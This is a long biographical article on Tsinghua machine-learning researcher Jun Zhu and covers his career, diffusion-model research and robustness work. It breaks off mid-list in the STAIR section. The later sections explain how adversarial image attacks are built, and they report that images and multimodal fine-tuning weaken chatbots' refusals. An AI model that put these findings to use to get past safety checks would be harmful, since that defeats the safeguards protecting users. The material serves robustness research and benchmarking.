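# Jun Zhu: Career, Research and Companies

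## Education, academic posts and honours

Jun Zhu (朱军) is a machine-learning researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where he holds the Bosch AI Professorship in the Department of Computer Science and Technology. He co-directs the TSAIL research group and co-founded RealAI, which sells AI security products, and Shengshu Technology, which makes the video generator Vidu.

Readers interested in AI safety mostly come across Zhu through his work on adversarial robustness. This is how well a model keeps giving correct answers on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has slightly altered to make the model get them wrong. Zhu's home page at Tsinghua University lists the subject among his current interests, and his group released Ares (Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Safety), a software library. The university's AI governance institute also has a profile of him on its website,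 *ZHU Jun*, but it describes him as a specialist in machine learning for text and images and mentions no policy work.

Most of his research is in probabilistic machine learning, which represents uncertainty with probability distributions and updates them from data. His best-known recent work is on diffusion models, which learn to generate images or video from random noise by removing the noise in steps.

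### Training at Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon

Zhu earned a bachelor's degree in 2005, a master's in 2007 and a doctorate in 2009, all in computer science at Tsinghua. He writes in *Short Biography* that his thesis advisor was Bo Zhang (张钹).

Bo Zhang is an academician of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and one of China's first generation of AI researchers. He took up the subject with his brother Ling in 1978, when it was deeply unfashionable. The journalist Zhang Liqing (张立庆, 2026), in *院士学长张钹返校，以AI哲思赋能附中育人新程*, reported a talk that Bo Zhang gave at his old school in Fujian on 20 September 2026. He told the pupils that he had found his earlier field, control engineering, too mature and had wanted a "no man's land" where new results were still possible. When a pupil asked how to balance governance against innovation, he answered that China must put development first, because it could govern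 AI only after mastering the technology. This is the view of Zhu's supervisor and is not evidence of Zhu's own. The two men have kept working together, and a Tsinghua University publication list includes a 2022 paper they co-wrote on diffusion models, thirteen years after Zhu's doctorate.

For much of his time as a student, from 2004 to 2007, Zhu also worked at Microsoft Research Asia, the company's research arm in Beijing, alongside Zaiqing Nie, Ji-Rong Wen, Lei Zhang and Wei-Ying Ma. The Chinese government then paid for him to visit Eric Xing's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and he returned by invitation in 2008.

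Xing works on statistical machine learning and founded that laboratory, SAILING, in 2004. He has been president of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi since January 2021. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) made him a fellow in 2016, partly for "new algorithms for learning probabilistic models". Zhu made his early reputation in a closely related area.

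After his doctorate, Zhu joined Xing's department, the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon, where he was a postdoctoral researcher, innovation fellow and project scientist from 2009 to 2011. He also worked on several projects with Fei-Fei Li at Stanford. He returned to Tsinghua in September 2011. He and Xing later helped organise a workshop at the 2014 International Conference on Machine Learning, and he held an adjunct post at Carnegie Mellon from 2015 to 2018.

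The Org's *Jun Zhu*, an entry on a website of company organisation charts, lists a PhD from Carnegie Mellon, taken between 2007 and 2011. The entry is clearly about the same man, since it also lists Shengshu and his Tsinghua posts, but it is wrong about the degree. Zhu's own account contradicts it, and so does Tsinghua University (2024), a news item from the department where he studied, which dates his doctorate there to 2009. The department's item should count for more than the half-dozen biographies that repeat the same dates, because several of those share whole sentences and probably derive from a single text.

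The entry is also inconsistent, since it lists Zhu as a postdoctoral fellow at Carnegie Mellon from September 2007, the year the supposed doctorate began. The China Computer Federation gave him its prize for distinguished doctoral dissertations in 2009, two years before the completion date listed by The Org. The most likely explanation is that the compiler mistook his whole period of visits and research posts in Pittsburgh for a course of study.

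The Org is still of some use for smaller details. It dates the adjunct post from August 2015 to August 2018, which fits the years Tsinghua gives. It is sensible to rely on the awarding institution for degrees and to use an aggregator only to refine dates that a better source already supports.

### TSAIL

The group's full name is the Tsinghua Statistical Artificial Intelligence and Learning Group. Zhu is its co-director, the title used both on his home page and in the department's 2024 news item. On a page about his research he writes "I am leading the TSAIL group", which could suggest that he is its only head but is compatible with sharing the job. An older Tsinghua University staff list, from the years after his return, has Bo Zhang as director, Zhu as co-director, two associate professors (Xiaolin Hu and Jianmin Li), two postdocs and many students. So a paper or a piece of software "from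 Zhu's lab" is the work of a sizeable group in which he is one of several senior people.

Safety-related work is one part of the Tsinghua SAIL Group's research. In its own overview, the group lists six lines of research, including probabilistic modelling, reinforcement learning with game theory, interpretable machine learning, and adversarial attacks and defences. A more recent list at Tsinghua University has twelve postdocs. Yinpeng Dong works on the interpretability and robustness of deep learning, and Xiaopei Zhu works on robust machine learning. Min Zhao studies video world models, which predict how a scene will change, including in response to actions.

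### Later posts

Zhu has received many titles since 2011, and it takes some care to establish which he still holds. Tsinghua University's *Professional Activities*, a list on his own website, gives starting years but often no end years. The newest profile, from Tsinghua University (2026), is dated 31 May 2026 and names only the Bosch chair and an associate deanship as current university posts, but it is a short speaker's biography and may omit other titles for brevity. The footer on his biography is unreliable as a guide to its date, since it gives the last update as December 2019 but appears below an award from 2024.

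| Post | Dates | Still held? |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy director, State Key Laboratory of Intelligent Technology and Systems | 2014–2018 | No |
| Director, Basic Theory Research Center, Institute for AI | from 2019 | Unclear |
| Director, Tsinghua-Bosch machine-learning centre | from 2020 | Probably |
| Chief scientist of machine learning, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | from 2021 | Unclear |
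| Bosch AI Professor | from 2022 | Yes, as of May 2026 |
| Deputy director, Institute for AI | by June 2024 | Unclear |
| Associate dean, Wuqiong College | by May 2026 | Yes, as of May 2026 |

Two of these posts depend on money from Bosch, the German engineering company. Tsinghua University reported that it and Bosch set up the joint centre on 6 March 2020 for five years, to study the theory of machine learning and its use in manufacturing, and signed a donation agreement for professorships the same day. Bosch put in 50 million yuan, about 6 million euros. In November 2024 it promised the same sum for another five years, according to a trade-press report, Adsale Plastics Network's *Bosch and Tsinghua University extend collaboration on AI research* (2024), so the centre is still running. Zhu is probably still its director, since his home page gives him that title in a version that mentions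 the launch of Vidu in April 2024. According to the same trade report, Bosch has also funded two academic chairs since 2022, each for five years. If Zhu holds one of the original two, his term would end in 2027.

VentureBeat's *Tsinghua University plans to open AI research center in China* named Bo Zhang and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao as leaders of the new Institute for AI. (It also called Zhang "dean" of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, of which he is a member.) Zhang was still the institute's director in September 2019, when the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Tsinghua University Unveils Research Center on Big Data Intelligence* quoted him in that role. He later became honorary dean, the title given in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua Launches Foundation Model Research Center*.

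Zhu rose within the same institute. The Tsinghua Laboratory of Brain and Intelligence's *Jun Zhu* (2021) lists him as head of the institute's centre for basic theory, a post he took up in May 2019 according to The Org, and as an assistant director of the laboratory. By the summer of 2024 he was deputy director of the institute, according to the biography that accompanied a prize that year.

Zhu's position at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute outside the university, has the least evidence behind it. His own list gives a start date of 2021 but no end date, and neither the department's 2024 news item nor the 2026 profile mentions the position, so these sources do not establish that he still holds it.

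Wuqiong College is the newest of these institutions and, unlike the others, is meant for educating undergraduates. It is one of four residential colleges that opened on 30 May 2025. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua inaugurates four residential colleges, explores talent cultivation pathways for the future* gives its focus as "core innovations and applications of artificial intelligence" and its dean as Zheng Li. As associate dean, Zhu helps train future AI specialists at the university beyond the students in his own group.

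### Honours

Zhu's biography lists more than twenty awards. Four are the most important, and some of these reveal much more about his work than others.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) made Zhu a fellow in its class of 2023 "for contributions to machine learning and its applications". IEEE's Chinese-language list, *2023 NEWLY ELEVATED FELLOWS*, prints the name 朱军 and the affiliation Tsinghua beside the citation. This helps identify him, because Jun Zhu is a common name and the English-language announcement gives no affiliation. According to the IEEE Computer Society (2022), the grade goes to senior members with at least five years' standing who have made important individual contributions to engineering, science or technology. The IEEE's board chose 319 fellows for 2023.

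AAAI elected him a fellow in 2024 "for significant contributions to the theory and practice of machine learning". Its members nominate candidates, and a committee of nine existing fellows considers them. The fellowship rewards sustained work, usually over at least ten years. The class of 2024 had only twelve people, so this is by far the more selective of the two fellowships.

Neither citation mentions robustness or safety, although AAAI does name such work when it is the reason for an election. It chose Cynthia Rudin in 2022 for "interpretable machine learning and trustworthy AI", and Kristian Hammond's 2023 citation includes "methods for safe AI". AAAI honoured Zhu for his machine-learning research in general, so any case for calling him a leading figure in AI safety has to rest on the research rather than the honour.

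Zhu's third fellowship came from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the large international society for computer scientists, which announced its class of 2025 in January 2026. His Tsinghua profile of May 2026 lists him as a fellow of all three bodies and puts his citations at more than 60,000, up from 29,000 in his prize biography two years earlier. Citation counts are a crude measure, and these biographical notes do not name a database, but a doubling in two years is consistent with the surge of interest in generative models.

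On 25 June 2024, Zhu received that year's Tan Kah Kee Young Scientist Award for information sciences. The Tan Kah Kee awards recognise original scientific and technological work done in China. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Bank of China set up the foundation behind them in 2003. The young scientist award began in 2010 and is given every two years in six fields.

The Tan Kah Kee Science Award Foundation recognised Zhu for one body of work, on making diffusion models faster and training them at scale. The foundation's *Jun Zhu* explains that a diffusion model starts from pure noise and usually needs 50 to 100 rounds of noise removal to produce a clean image, so it takes 50 to 100 times as long as other kinds of generative model. Zhu's team found ways to produce good images in 10 to 15 rounds without retraining the model, and also designed a new network architecture for the purpose.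 The foundation's account reads like the team's own summary of its achievements, and the underlying papers are a better place to check its claims that the team was first.

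## Research on probabilistic models and diffusion models

Zhu worked on probabilistic models of text and images for over a decade before the diffusion papers that won him the Tan Kah Kee award. He was the first author of the main early papers, which he wrote with Eric Xing. Other members of his group are the first authors on the diffusion papers, and Zhu is usually the last author and a corresponding author. In machine learning, those positions customarily go to the senior researchers who supervise a project.

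### Topic models and regularized Bayesian inference

A topic model finds themes in a collection of documents without human labels. In the standard version, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), each topic is a probability distribution over words and each document is a mixture of topics. An article about a strike by hockey players might be 70% sport and 30% labour relations. These proportions summarise the document compactly, and a researcher can use them as input to a classifier that predicts, for example, which newsgroup a message came from.

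When this is done in two stages, LDA learns its topics without the labels, so the topics that best explain the words may be little use for the prediction. Zhu, Ahmed and Xing (2009) trained the topic model and the classifier together in *MedLDA*, using a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates classes by as wide a margin as possible. Zhu did the work while visiting Carnegie Mellon.

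MedLDA minimises the sum of three terms: how badly the topics explain the words, how far the classifier's weights are from a prior distribution, and a penalty for each document that the classifier gets wrong or gets right by too small a margin. The algorithm alternates between updating the topics and updating the classifier. Only documents near the boundary between two classes, or on the wrong side of it, shift the topics towards ones that better distinguish the classes.

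The main test was on 20 Newsgroups, a standard set of postings from 20 online discussion groups. The baselines were the two-stage method and two earlier topic models that also used labels, sLDA and DiscLDA. MedLDA beat all of them at telling postings about atheism from postings about religion. It also did better at sorting postings into all 20 groups, but the gain was large only with about 80 topics or more. Training a second SVM on MedLDA's topics brought no further benefit, which is good evidence that the joint training had already built the label information into the topics. On movie reviews, where the task was to predict a rating, MedLDA was only slightly better than sLDA, and mostly with 15 topics or fewer.

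Zhu, Chen and Xing (2012), in *Bayesian Inference with Posterior Regularization and applications to Infinite Latent SVMs*, turned this idea into a general framework. Bayes' rule combines a prior distribution over models with the evidence to give a posterior distribution. The same posterior is also the solution of a minimisation problem, and once the rule is in that form one can add further terms to it. Regularized Bayesian inference, or RegBayes, minimises

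KL(q(M) ‖ π(M)) − E_q[log p(D | M)] + U(ξ), subject to q(M) ∈ P(ξ)

The symbols are as follows:

- M is a candidate model and D is the observed data.
- π(M) is the prior, and p(D | M) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if M is true.
- q(M) is the distribution to be found, and E_q is an average over it.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical.
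- P(ξ) is the set of distributions that meet some extra requirements, give or take an amount of slack ξ.
- U(ξ) is the price of that slack.

Without the requirements and the price, the best q is exactly the ordinary Bayesian posterior.

Suppose, for example, that type A coins land heads 40% of the time and type B coins 80%, and that each type has a prior probability of one half. After one toss that lands heads, Bayes' rule gives A a probability of 1/3 and B a probability of 2/3. Now suppose that relying on A hurts performance on a later task, so q(A), the new probability of A, must be at most ξ, with a penalty of 0.69 × ξ, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. The solution multiplies A's weight by e^−0.69, which is one half, and then rescales, so the weights 1/6 and 2/3 become probabilities of 1/5 and 4/5. The objective falls from 0.742 at the ordinary posterior to 0.693 at the new distribution,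 so the new distribution is preferred even though it fits the prior and the toss slightly less well.

In the paper's own applications, the penalty is the one SVMs use for small margins, much as in MedLDA. The new models also learn the number of hidden features from the data, so researchers don't have to set it beforehand. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the classification model was 56.3% accurate on 1,078 video frames in five categories and 53.3% accurate on 3,411 Flickr photographs of 13 kinds of animal. The best earlier model scored 56.6% and 53.8%, but only after a search for the right number of features, so the practical gain was mainly convenience. Zhu and colleagues wrote that their model was much better than two-stage methods. This is true of the photographs, where the best two-stage method scored 50.0%, but not of accuracy on the video frames, where one reached 56.5%.

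One objection is that the extra penalty is not evidence, so a distribution shaped by it no longer expresses what the data support. Zhu and his co-authors partly accept this. They show that sometimes no combination of prior and likelihood could produce the result, and they regard this as flexibility. They also warn that the result might not converge to the truth as data accumulate, a question they leave to later work.

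The group also released software. According to Zhu's home page at Tsinghua University, ZhuSuan is a library for Bayesian deep learning, which combines neural networks with probability distributions over their unknowns. Tianshou is a library for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Jiayi Weng is the first author of the paper on Tianshou, according to Tsinghua University's *Publications*.

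### Faster sampling in 2022

In early 2022, generating a single image with a diffusion model could still take a thousand passes through the network. In two papers, Zhu's group reduced that number without retraining the network. Both papers used Fréchet inception distance (FID) to measure image quality. A lower FID means the statistics of the generated images are closer to those of real ones.

At each step, the sampler draws a slightly cleaner image from a bell curve. The network supplies the mean, but researchers usually chose the variance, which is the amount of randomness to add, by hand. Their choices worked tolerably over a thousand steps but badly over ten or fifty.

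Bao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Analytic-DPM*, proved that the best variance has an exact formula. For the noise process used in DDIM, a popular fast sampler, it is

σₙ² = (√(Bₙ/aₙ) − √Bₙ₋₁)² × (1 − BₙΓₙ)

Here σₙ² is the variance for step n, Bₙ is the variance of the noise that has built up by step n, and aₙ is the fraction of the previous image's variance that remains after the step. The model's designer sets Bₙ and aₙ, so only Γₙ is unknown. Γₙ is the average squared length of the score, divided by the number of dimensions in the image. The score is a vector that points in the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable, and a trained diffusion model already estimates it. The last factor in the formula measures how much uncertainty about the noise remains once the noisy image is known, and the variance is zero if none remains.

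In practice, the method adds noise to some real images at each level, runs the trained network on them and averages the squared scores. As few as 10 to 100 samples per level are enough, and the averages can be reused every time the model runs. The method then puts these averages into the formula and trims any result outside limits that the paper also derives. Trimming matters because the network estimates the score imperfectly, and a short run with large steps can magnify the error.

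The researchers compared the method with DDIM and the original DDPM sampler on four image collections: CIFAR10 (small photographs of objects), CelebA (faces), ImageNet at 64×64 pixels and LSUN Bedroom. With 50 steps on CIFAR10, the new variance improved DDIM's FID from 7.74 to 4.04.

The paper's formula is a more lasting contribution than its speed-up. The headline speed-up of 20 to 80 times is relative to a full run of 1,000 or 4,000 steps, and the advantage over the best faster sampling methods of the time was much smaller. To reach an FID of about 6 on CIFAR10, Analytic-DPM needed 25 steps and a well-tuned DDIM needed 30. To reach the same FID on LSUN Bedroom, Analytic-DPM needed 100 steps, while an improved version of DDPM that learns its variances in training needed 90.

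Fan Bao, the first author, did this work during an internship at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab. Chongxuan Li of Renmin University and Zhu were the corresponding authors, and Bo Zhang, Zhu's former supervisor, was the fourth author.

Cheng Lu led the next advance, with Zhu as the last of six authors. *DPM-Solver* (2022) starts from an earlier discovery that one can drop the randomness altogether. Sampling then means solving an ordinary differential equation, which describes how the image x changes as the noise level falls:

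dx/dt = f(t)x + (g(t)²/2σₜ) ε(x, t)

The functions f and g come from the noise schedule, σₜ is the noise level at time t, and ε(x, t) is the network's estimate of the noise in x. The term f(t)x is linear in x, and mathematicians have long known how to solve such terms exactly. Earlier samplers passed the whole right-hand side to a general-purpose solver, which approximated the linear term along with the nonlinear one. One such solver needed about 60 passes through the network on CIFAR10.

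Lu and his co-authors solved the linear part exactly and approximated only the part that contains the network. They also replaced time with a better variable, the logarithm of the ratio of signal to noise, which simplifies what is left. In its simplest version, a step from time s to a less noisy time t is

xₜ = (αₜ/αₛ)xₛ − σₜ(eʰ − 1) ε(xₛ, s)

where αₜ is the strength of the original image at time t and h is the increase in log(α/σ) over the step. The first term is exact. The second assumes that the network's estimate stays constant throughout the step, which is the only approximation. More accurate versions run the network at one or two points in between to track how the estimate changes.

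*DPM-Solver* reports an FID on CIFAR10 of 4.70 after 10 passes through the network and 2.87 after 20, so image quality is somewhat lower with 10 passes. Across several datasets, it reports a speed-up of 4 to 16 times over the best earlier samplers that needed no training. This figure is more meaningful than Analytic-DPM's because it is measured against the strongest alternatives. It also supports the prize foundation's account.

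### U-ViT and the claim to be first

In 2022, most image diffusion models used a U-Net, a convolutional network that processes an image through small local filters. A U-Net shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it again, with direct links from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. Elsewhere in computer vision, transformers were replacing convolutional networks. A transformer cuts its input into pieces called tokens and processes each token using information from all the others.

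In *All are Worth Words* (2022), Bao, Nie and colleagues built U-ViT, a transformer for diffusion. Zhu and Li were again the corresponding authors. For a 256×256-pixel picture, an existing autoencoder first compresses the image to a 32×32 grid. U-ViT cuts a noisy version of this grid into 2×2 patches, each of which becomes a token. The time step and the condition, such as the class of object to draw, also become one token each, while a text prompt becomes a series of tokens. All the tokens go through the same layers, and the output is an estimate of the noise.

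U-ViT keeps one feature of the U-Net, the long links from early layers to late ones. The researchers reasoned that predicting noise depends on fine detail, which a deep network tends to lose. The largest U-ViT has 29 layers and 14 such links. Concatenating the early and late signals and letting the network learn how to mix them worked best. Adding the early signal to the late one did not help, since a transformer already carries its early signals forward by addition.

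On ImageNet at 256×256 pixels, U-ViT reached an FID of 2.29, while the best comparable U-Net, in a latent diffusion model, reached 3.60. The U-ViT was somewhat larger, with 501 million parameters against 400 million. The paper's results only partly support its description of U-ViT as "comparable if not superior" to a U-Net of similar size. U-ViT did worse on ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, where a U-ViT with 287 million parameters scored 4.26 and a U-Net with 296 million scored 2.07. At 512×512 pixels, the best U-Net system was also slightly ahead, with 3.85 against 4.05.

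Zhu's home page at Tsinghua University calls U-ViT "the first diffusion transformer architecture with strong scalability" and names it as the basis of the video generator Vidu. The claim depends on the qualifier "with strong scalability", because U-ViT was not the first diffusion transformer. Bao and colleagues themselves cite earlier diffusion models that contain transformers. VQ-Diffusion used one to generate images from a fixed vocabulary of image tokens, and GenViT used a small vision transformer much as U-ViT does, with far worse results (an FID of 20.20 on CIFAR10 against U-ViT's 3.11).

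The more serious rival is DiT, short for Diffusion Transformer, which William Peebles and Saining Xie introduced in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*.

| | U-ViT | DiT |
|---|---|---|
| First posted | September 2022 | December 2022 |
| How time and condition enter | As extra tokens | By adjusting the normalisation layers |
| Long links from early to late layers | Yes | No |
| Main test of scaling | Depth, width and patch size, each varied on CIFAR10 | Four network sizes and three patch sizes on ImageNet |
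| Largest network | 501 million parameters | 675 million parameters |
| Best FID on ImageNet 256×256 | 2.29 | 2.27 |

U-ViT predates DiT by three months. This is less certain for its results than for its name, because the group revised the paper before it appeared at a conference in 2023 and may have added some of the figures after DiT came out.

The evidence on scaling favours DiT. Peebles and Xie found that image quality improved steadily as they spent more computation on each image, across 12 combinations of network and patch size. In U-ViT's main scaling test, on CIFAR10, going from 9 layers to 13 helped, but 17 did no better, and widening the network also stopped helping after a point. CIFAR10 is a small dataset and the training runs were short, so this plateau does not show that U-ViT scales badly. On ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, more than doubling the network's size improved the FID from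 5.85 to 4.26, but this single comparison is weak support for "strong scalability". Bao's larger follow-up, which Tsinghua University lists as *One Transformer Fits All Distributions in Multi-Modal Diffusion at Scale*, came out in 2023, after DiT.

The two teams also disagreed about design. Bao and his co-authors found that feeding in the time as a token worked better than adjusting the normalisation layers, while Peebles and Xie found the reverse with a refined version of that adjustment. Bao's team also called the long links crucial, but they are not necessary, since DiT matched U-ViT's best score without them. They may still make training more efficient, because DiT was larger and trained for longer. U-ViT is best described as an early diffusion transformer that came out shortly before DiT and performed about as well. Peebles and Xie deserve most of the credit for showing that such models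 improve reliably with scale.

### Work in 2025 and 2026

The methods of 2022 are now part of the history of the field, and the group has moved on to video, where the cost of generation is far higher. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *TurboDiffusion*, combined several techniques to speed up Wan, a family of open video models from Alibaba. Unlike Analytic-DPM and DPM-Solver, their system requires further training. It has four main parts:

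- **Low-precision attention.** Attention is the operation by which tokens draw on one another, and it dominates the cost of long videos. SageAttention carries it out with less precise numbers.
- **Sparse attention.** The model computes full attention for only about 10% of the connections between tokens, after fine-tuning to get used to this.
- **Distillation.** A method called rCM trains a student model to do in three or four steps what the original does in 100.
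- **8-bit numbers.** The system stores the network's weights in 8 bits, which roughly halves the size of the model, and does much of the remaining arithmetic at the same precision.

The team fine-tunes for sparse attention and distils the model in parallel, then merges the two sets of changes into one network.

On a single RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, the time to generate a five-second clip with the smallest Wan model fell from 184 seconds to 1.9. With a 14-billion-parameter model at higher resolution, it fell from 4,767 seconds to 24, almost 200 times faster. The gain over the nearest competitor, an existing accelerator called FastVideo, was only about threefold, since FastVideo took 5.3 and 72.6 seconds on the same two tasks. The timings leave out encoding the prompt and decoding the finished video, and they come from three-step runs, although the authors recommend four steps for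 consistently good quality. Their claim that quality holds up rests on side-by-side frames from sample videos, which is weak evidence because motion is hard to judge from still frames.

Jintao Zhang, Kaiwen Zheng, Kai Jiang and Haoxu Wang are joint first authors on TurboDiffusion. Zhu is the corresponding author, affiliated with both Tsinghua and Shengshu. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists separate papers on the components under *Jun Zhu 0001*. Zhang is the first author on the SageAttention and sparse attention papers, and Zheng on the rCM paper. Jianfei Chen, a Tsinghua colleague, is the last author on both of Zhang's papers, with Zhu just before him, which suggests that Chen supervised much of the work on attention.

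The same bibliography's entries up to January 2026 include several of the group's uses of diffusion models beyond images. Songming Liu led RDT-1B, a diffusion model for controlling two-armed robots, and Yao Feng led Vidar, which applies video diffusion to the same problem. Hongzhe Bi and colleagues posted Motus, a world model, in December 2025. Zheng's DiffusionNFT applies reinforcement learning to diffusion models, and Yusheng Dai's Omni2Sound, from January 2026, generates sound from video and text. Zhu is a co-author of all five. The group has also continued its earlier work on probability, for example in a 2025 journal paper led by Peng Cui on forecasts with reliable uncertainty estimates.

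dblp gives Zhu a number to separate him from others of the same name, but its long list of his publications still needs to be read with care. It includes a 2024 article on recycling construction waste that is almost certainly by another Jun Zhu.

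## Robustness experiments and public statements on AI safety

While part of Zhu's group built generative models, another part studied how to make models fail and how to defend them. The early experiments were on image classifiers, and the later ones are on chatbots and models that accept both text and images.

### What robustness means

Let x be an image, y its correct label and C a classifier. An attacker who wants any wrong answer looks for an altered image x′ such that

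C(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two images, and ε is the largest distance allowed. A common measure of distance is the biggest change to any single pixel value. These values usually run from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 lets the attacker change each one by up to 8, which is hard to see. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model give a particular wrong answer.

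A hypothetical classifier takes only two pixel values, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and outputs "cat" whenever 3a − 2b is above zero. If a is 0.50 and b is 0.70, the score is 0.10 and the output is "cat". An attacker who can change each value by up to ε does best by lowering a and raising b by ε, which reduces the score by 5ε. An ε of 0.02 is enough to change the output, so an attack limited to 4/255 (about 0.016) fails, but one limited to 8/255 (about 0.031) can succeed. A real photograph has many thousands of values, and tiny changes to all of them can add up in the same way.

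Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. Suppose a model classifies nine of ten images correctly, and an attack changes its answer on four of those nine. Its accuracy under that attack is 50%. If a second attack works on one of the remaining five, robust accuracy is at most 40%. Researchers cannot try every possible alteration, so testing with attacks gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy.

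### The 2017 competition

Attackers often cannot inspect the model they want to fool. They can instead alter images to fool a model of their own and hope the target makes the same mistakes. Older methods that altered images in many small steps fooled the attacker's own model almost every time, but they often failed on other models because the alterations fitted the first one too closely.

In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), Dong, Liao and colleagues applied momentum, a standard optimisation technique in which each step keeps some of the direction of earlier steps, to adversarial attacks. In one test on ImageNet photographs, the share of altered images that also fooled an unfamiliar network rose from 22.8% to 48.8%. Against a network trained to resist attacks, it rose only from 4.1% to 7.8%. Zhu was the corresponding author.

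A TSAIL team of six, including Zhu, entered this attack and a defence in a competition that Google Brain organised for the 2017 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS). The organisers ran the attacks against the defences on 5,000 secret images, with the maximum change to each pixel set between 4/255 and 16/255 of the full pixel range. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues report that TSAIL won all three tracks.

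| Track | Entries | TSAIL's score | Runner-up | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, any wrong answer | 91 | 78.2% | 77.7% | 34.6% |
| Attack, chosen wrong answer | 65 | 40.2% | 36.9% | 20.0% |
| Defence | 107 | 95.3% | 92.4% | 77.3% |

TSAIL's defence was a network that tried to remove the alterations before the image reached the classifier. It did much less well in the worst case, with 11.8% accuracy against the single most damaging attack, while a defence that finished 24th overall kept 53.6%. The worst case matters more for security, because a real attacker will use whatever works. Kurakin and colleagues also warn that defences of this type have failed when the attacker knows about them.

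Other researchers soon improved on the winning attack. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (March 2018) reports an average success rate of 73.0% against a set of defences that included the competition's top three, compared with 66.4% for TSAIL's momentum attack. Researchers still use the momentum attack as a standard point of comparison, as in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025).

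### Measuring robustness with curves

The group next worked on a fairer way to compare attacks and defences. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Dong, Fu and colleagues tested 16 image classifiers, most with some kind of defence, against 15 attacks. The paper appeared at a conference in 2020, and the group released its software as the Ares library.

These are some of the results on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255:

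| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | Attacker has full access (BIM) | Attacker can only send queries (NES) | Attacker can only send queries (NAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD-AT | 87.3% | 48.3% | 65.5% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.8% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| RSE | 86.1% | 23.5% | 79.7% | 48.6% |

PGD-AT and TRADES are forms of adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary ones. RSE adds random noise inside the network. It appeared to be the best defence against the query attack NES, but a different query attack cut its accuracy by more than 30 points. Dong and his co-authors think the noise makes the model's outputs too erratic for NES to use. They concluded that adversarial training produced the most robust models, though it somewhat reduced accuracy on unaltered images and required a lot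 of computation.

The ranking also depends on ε. TRADES was more accurate than PGD-AT under full-access attacks when ε was 0.05, but less accurate when it was 0.15. A single score would hide this, so the benchmark plots accuracy over a range of ε values. It also plots accuracy against the number of steps or queries an attacker may use. If one model's accuracy falls to zero after 10 steps and another's after 100, the second is harder to break.

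The group's own momentum attack was meant to improve on an older method, but it did no better when the researchers built adversarial examples on one CIFAR-10 model and tried them on others. Momentum did help on ImageNet, where the images are much larger.

The benchmark used the same attack settings for every defence, which is a weakness because a determined attacker would adjust them. In *RobustBench*, a separate benchmark, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) warn that faulty testing often makes models look more robust than they are. Their standard set of attacks produced lower robustness figures than the original papers for almost every defence in a large study. The 2019 figures are therefore also best read as upper limits. Zhu later co-authored another study of the subject, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023).

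A successful attack on a deployed system proves that it has a weakness, but a failed attack proves much less, since someone may invent a better one. Real attackers also don't have to keep to a small ε, and a model trained to resist slight changes across the whole image may still fail when someone makes a large change to the background. But angle and lighting make an attack less precise if it has to work through a camera, and a deployed product may also have filters or human checks around the model. Benchmarks like this one can show which classifier is weaker under the same rules, but not how often attacks on a product would succeed or how much harm they would do.

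### Multimodal models

By 2024 the group was applying these ideas to much larger models. Concordia AI, an organisation that follows AI safety work in China, mentions two examples in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024): a study by TSAIL and RealAI of image attacks on Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V, and TSAIL's work on simulated threats to systems of several AI agents.

In *MultiTrust* (2024), Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested 21 models that accept images and text, four of them proprietary, on 32 tasks covering truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness and privacy. Zhu and Yinpeng Dong were the corresponding authors. Most models still had the old weakness of image classifiers. They could caption pictures of simple objects with over 90% accuracy, but their accuracy fell below 20% when the researchers altered the pictures.

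GPT-4V and Claude 3 did best overall. On average they declined to describe 69.5% of a set of pornographic and violent images, while most open models declined none. More capable models tended to be more trustworthy, but the correlation was only 0.60.

Pictures affected the models' behaviour even on tasks that needed only text. In one privacy test, a version of MiniGPT-4 built on Meta's Llama 2 refused every request for personal information when no picture was included. It refused 67% with an irrelevant picture and 24% with a relevant one.

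The researchers also compared MiniGPT-4 with mPLUG-Owl2. Both use Llama 2, but MiniGPT-4 leaves it unchanged, while mPLUG-Owl2's developers trained it further. mPLUG-Owl2 was much better at identifying risks in pictures (81% against 43%), yet in one test it refused only 14.5% of harmful requests, compared with 79.5% for MiniGPT-4. Zhang and colleagues took this as evidence that multimodal training can undo a language model's safety training. This explanation is plausible, but the two models differ in other ways too.

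### Training language models to reason about safety

Developers usually train chatbots to refuse harmful requests immediately. In *STAIR* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argued that a model trained this way refuses by reflex, which fails when someone disguises the request. They proposed having the model reason about the risks before it answers. Zhu was the last of ten authors and one of three corresponding authors.

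The training has three stages:

1. GPT-4o rewrites the answers to 20,000 prompts as step-by-step reasoning, and the model learns to copy the format.
2. The model tries several possible next steps at each point in its reasoning, follows them to a final answer and rates the answers itself. It then learns to prefer the steps that led to higher ratings. The researchers run this stage three times.
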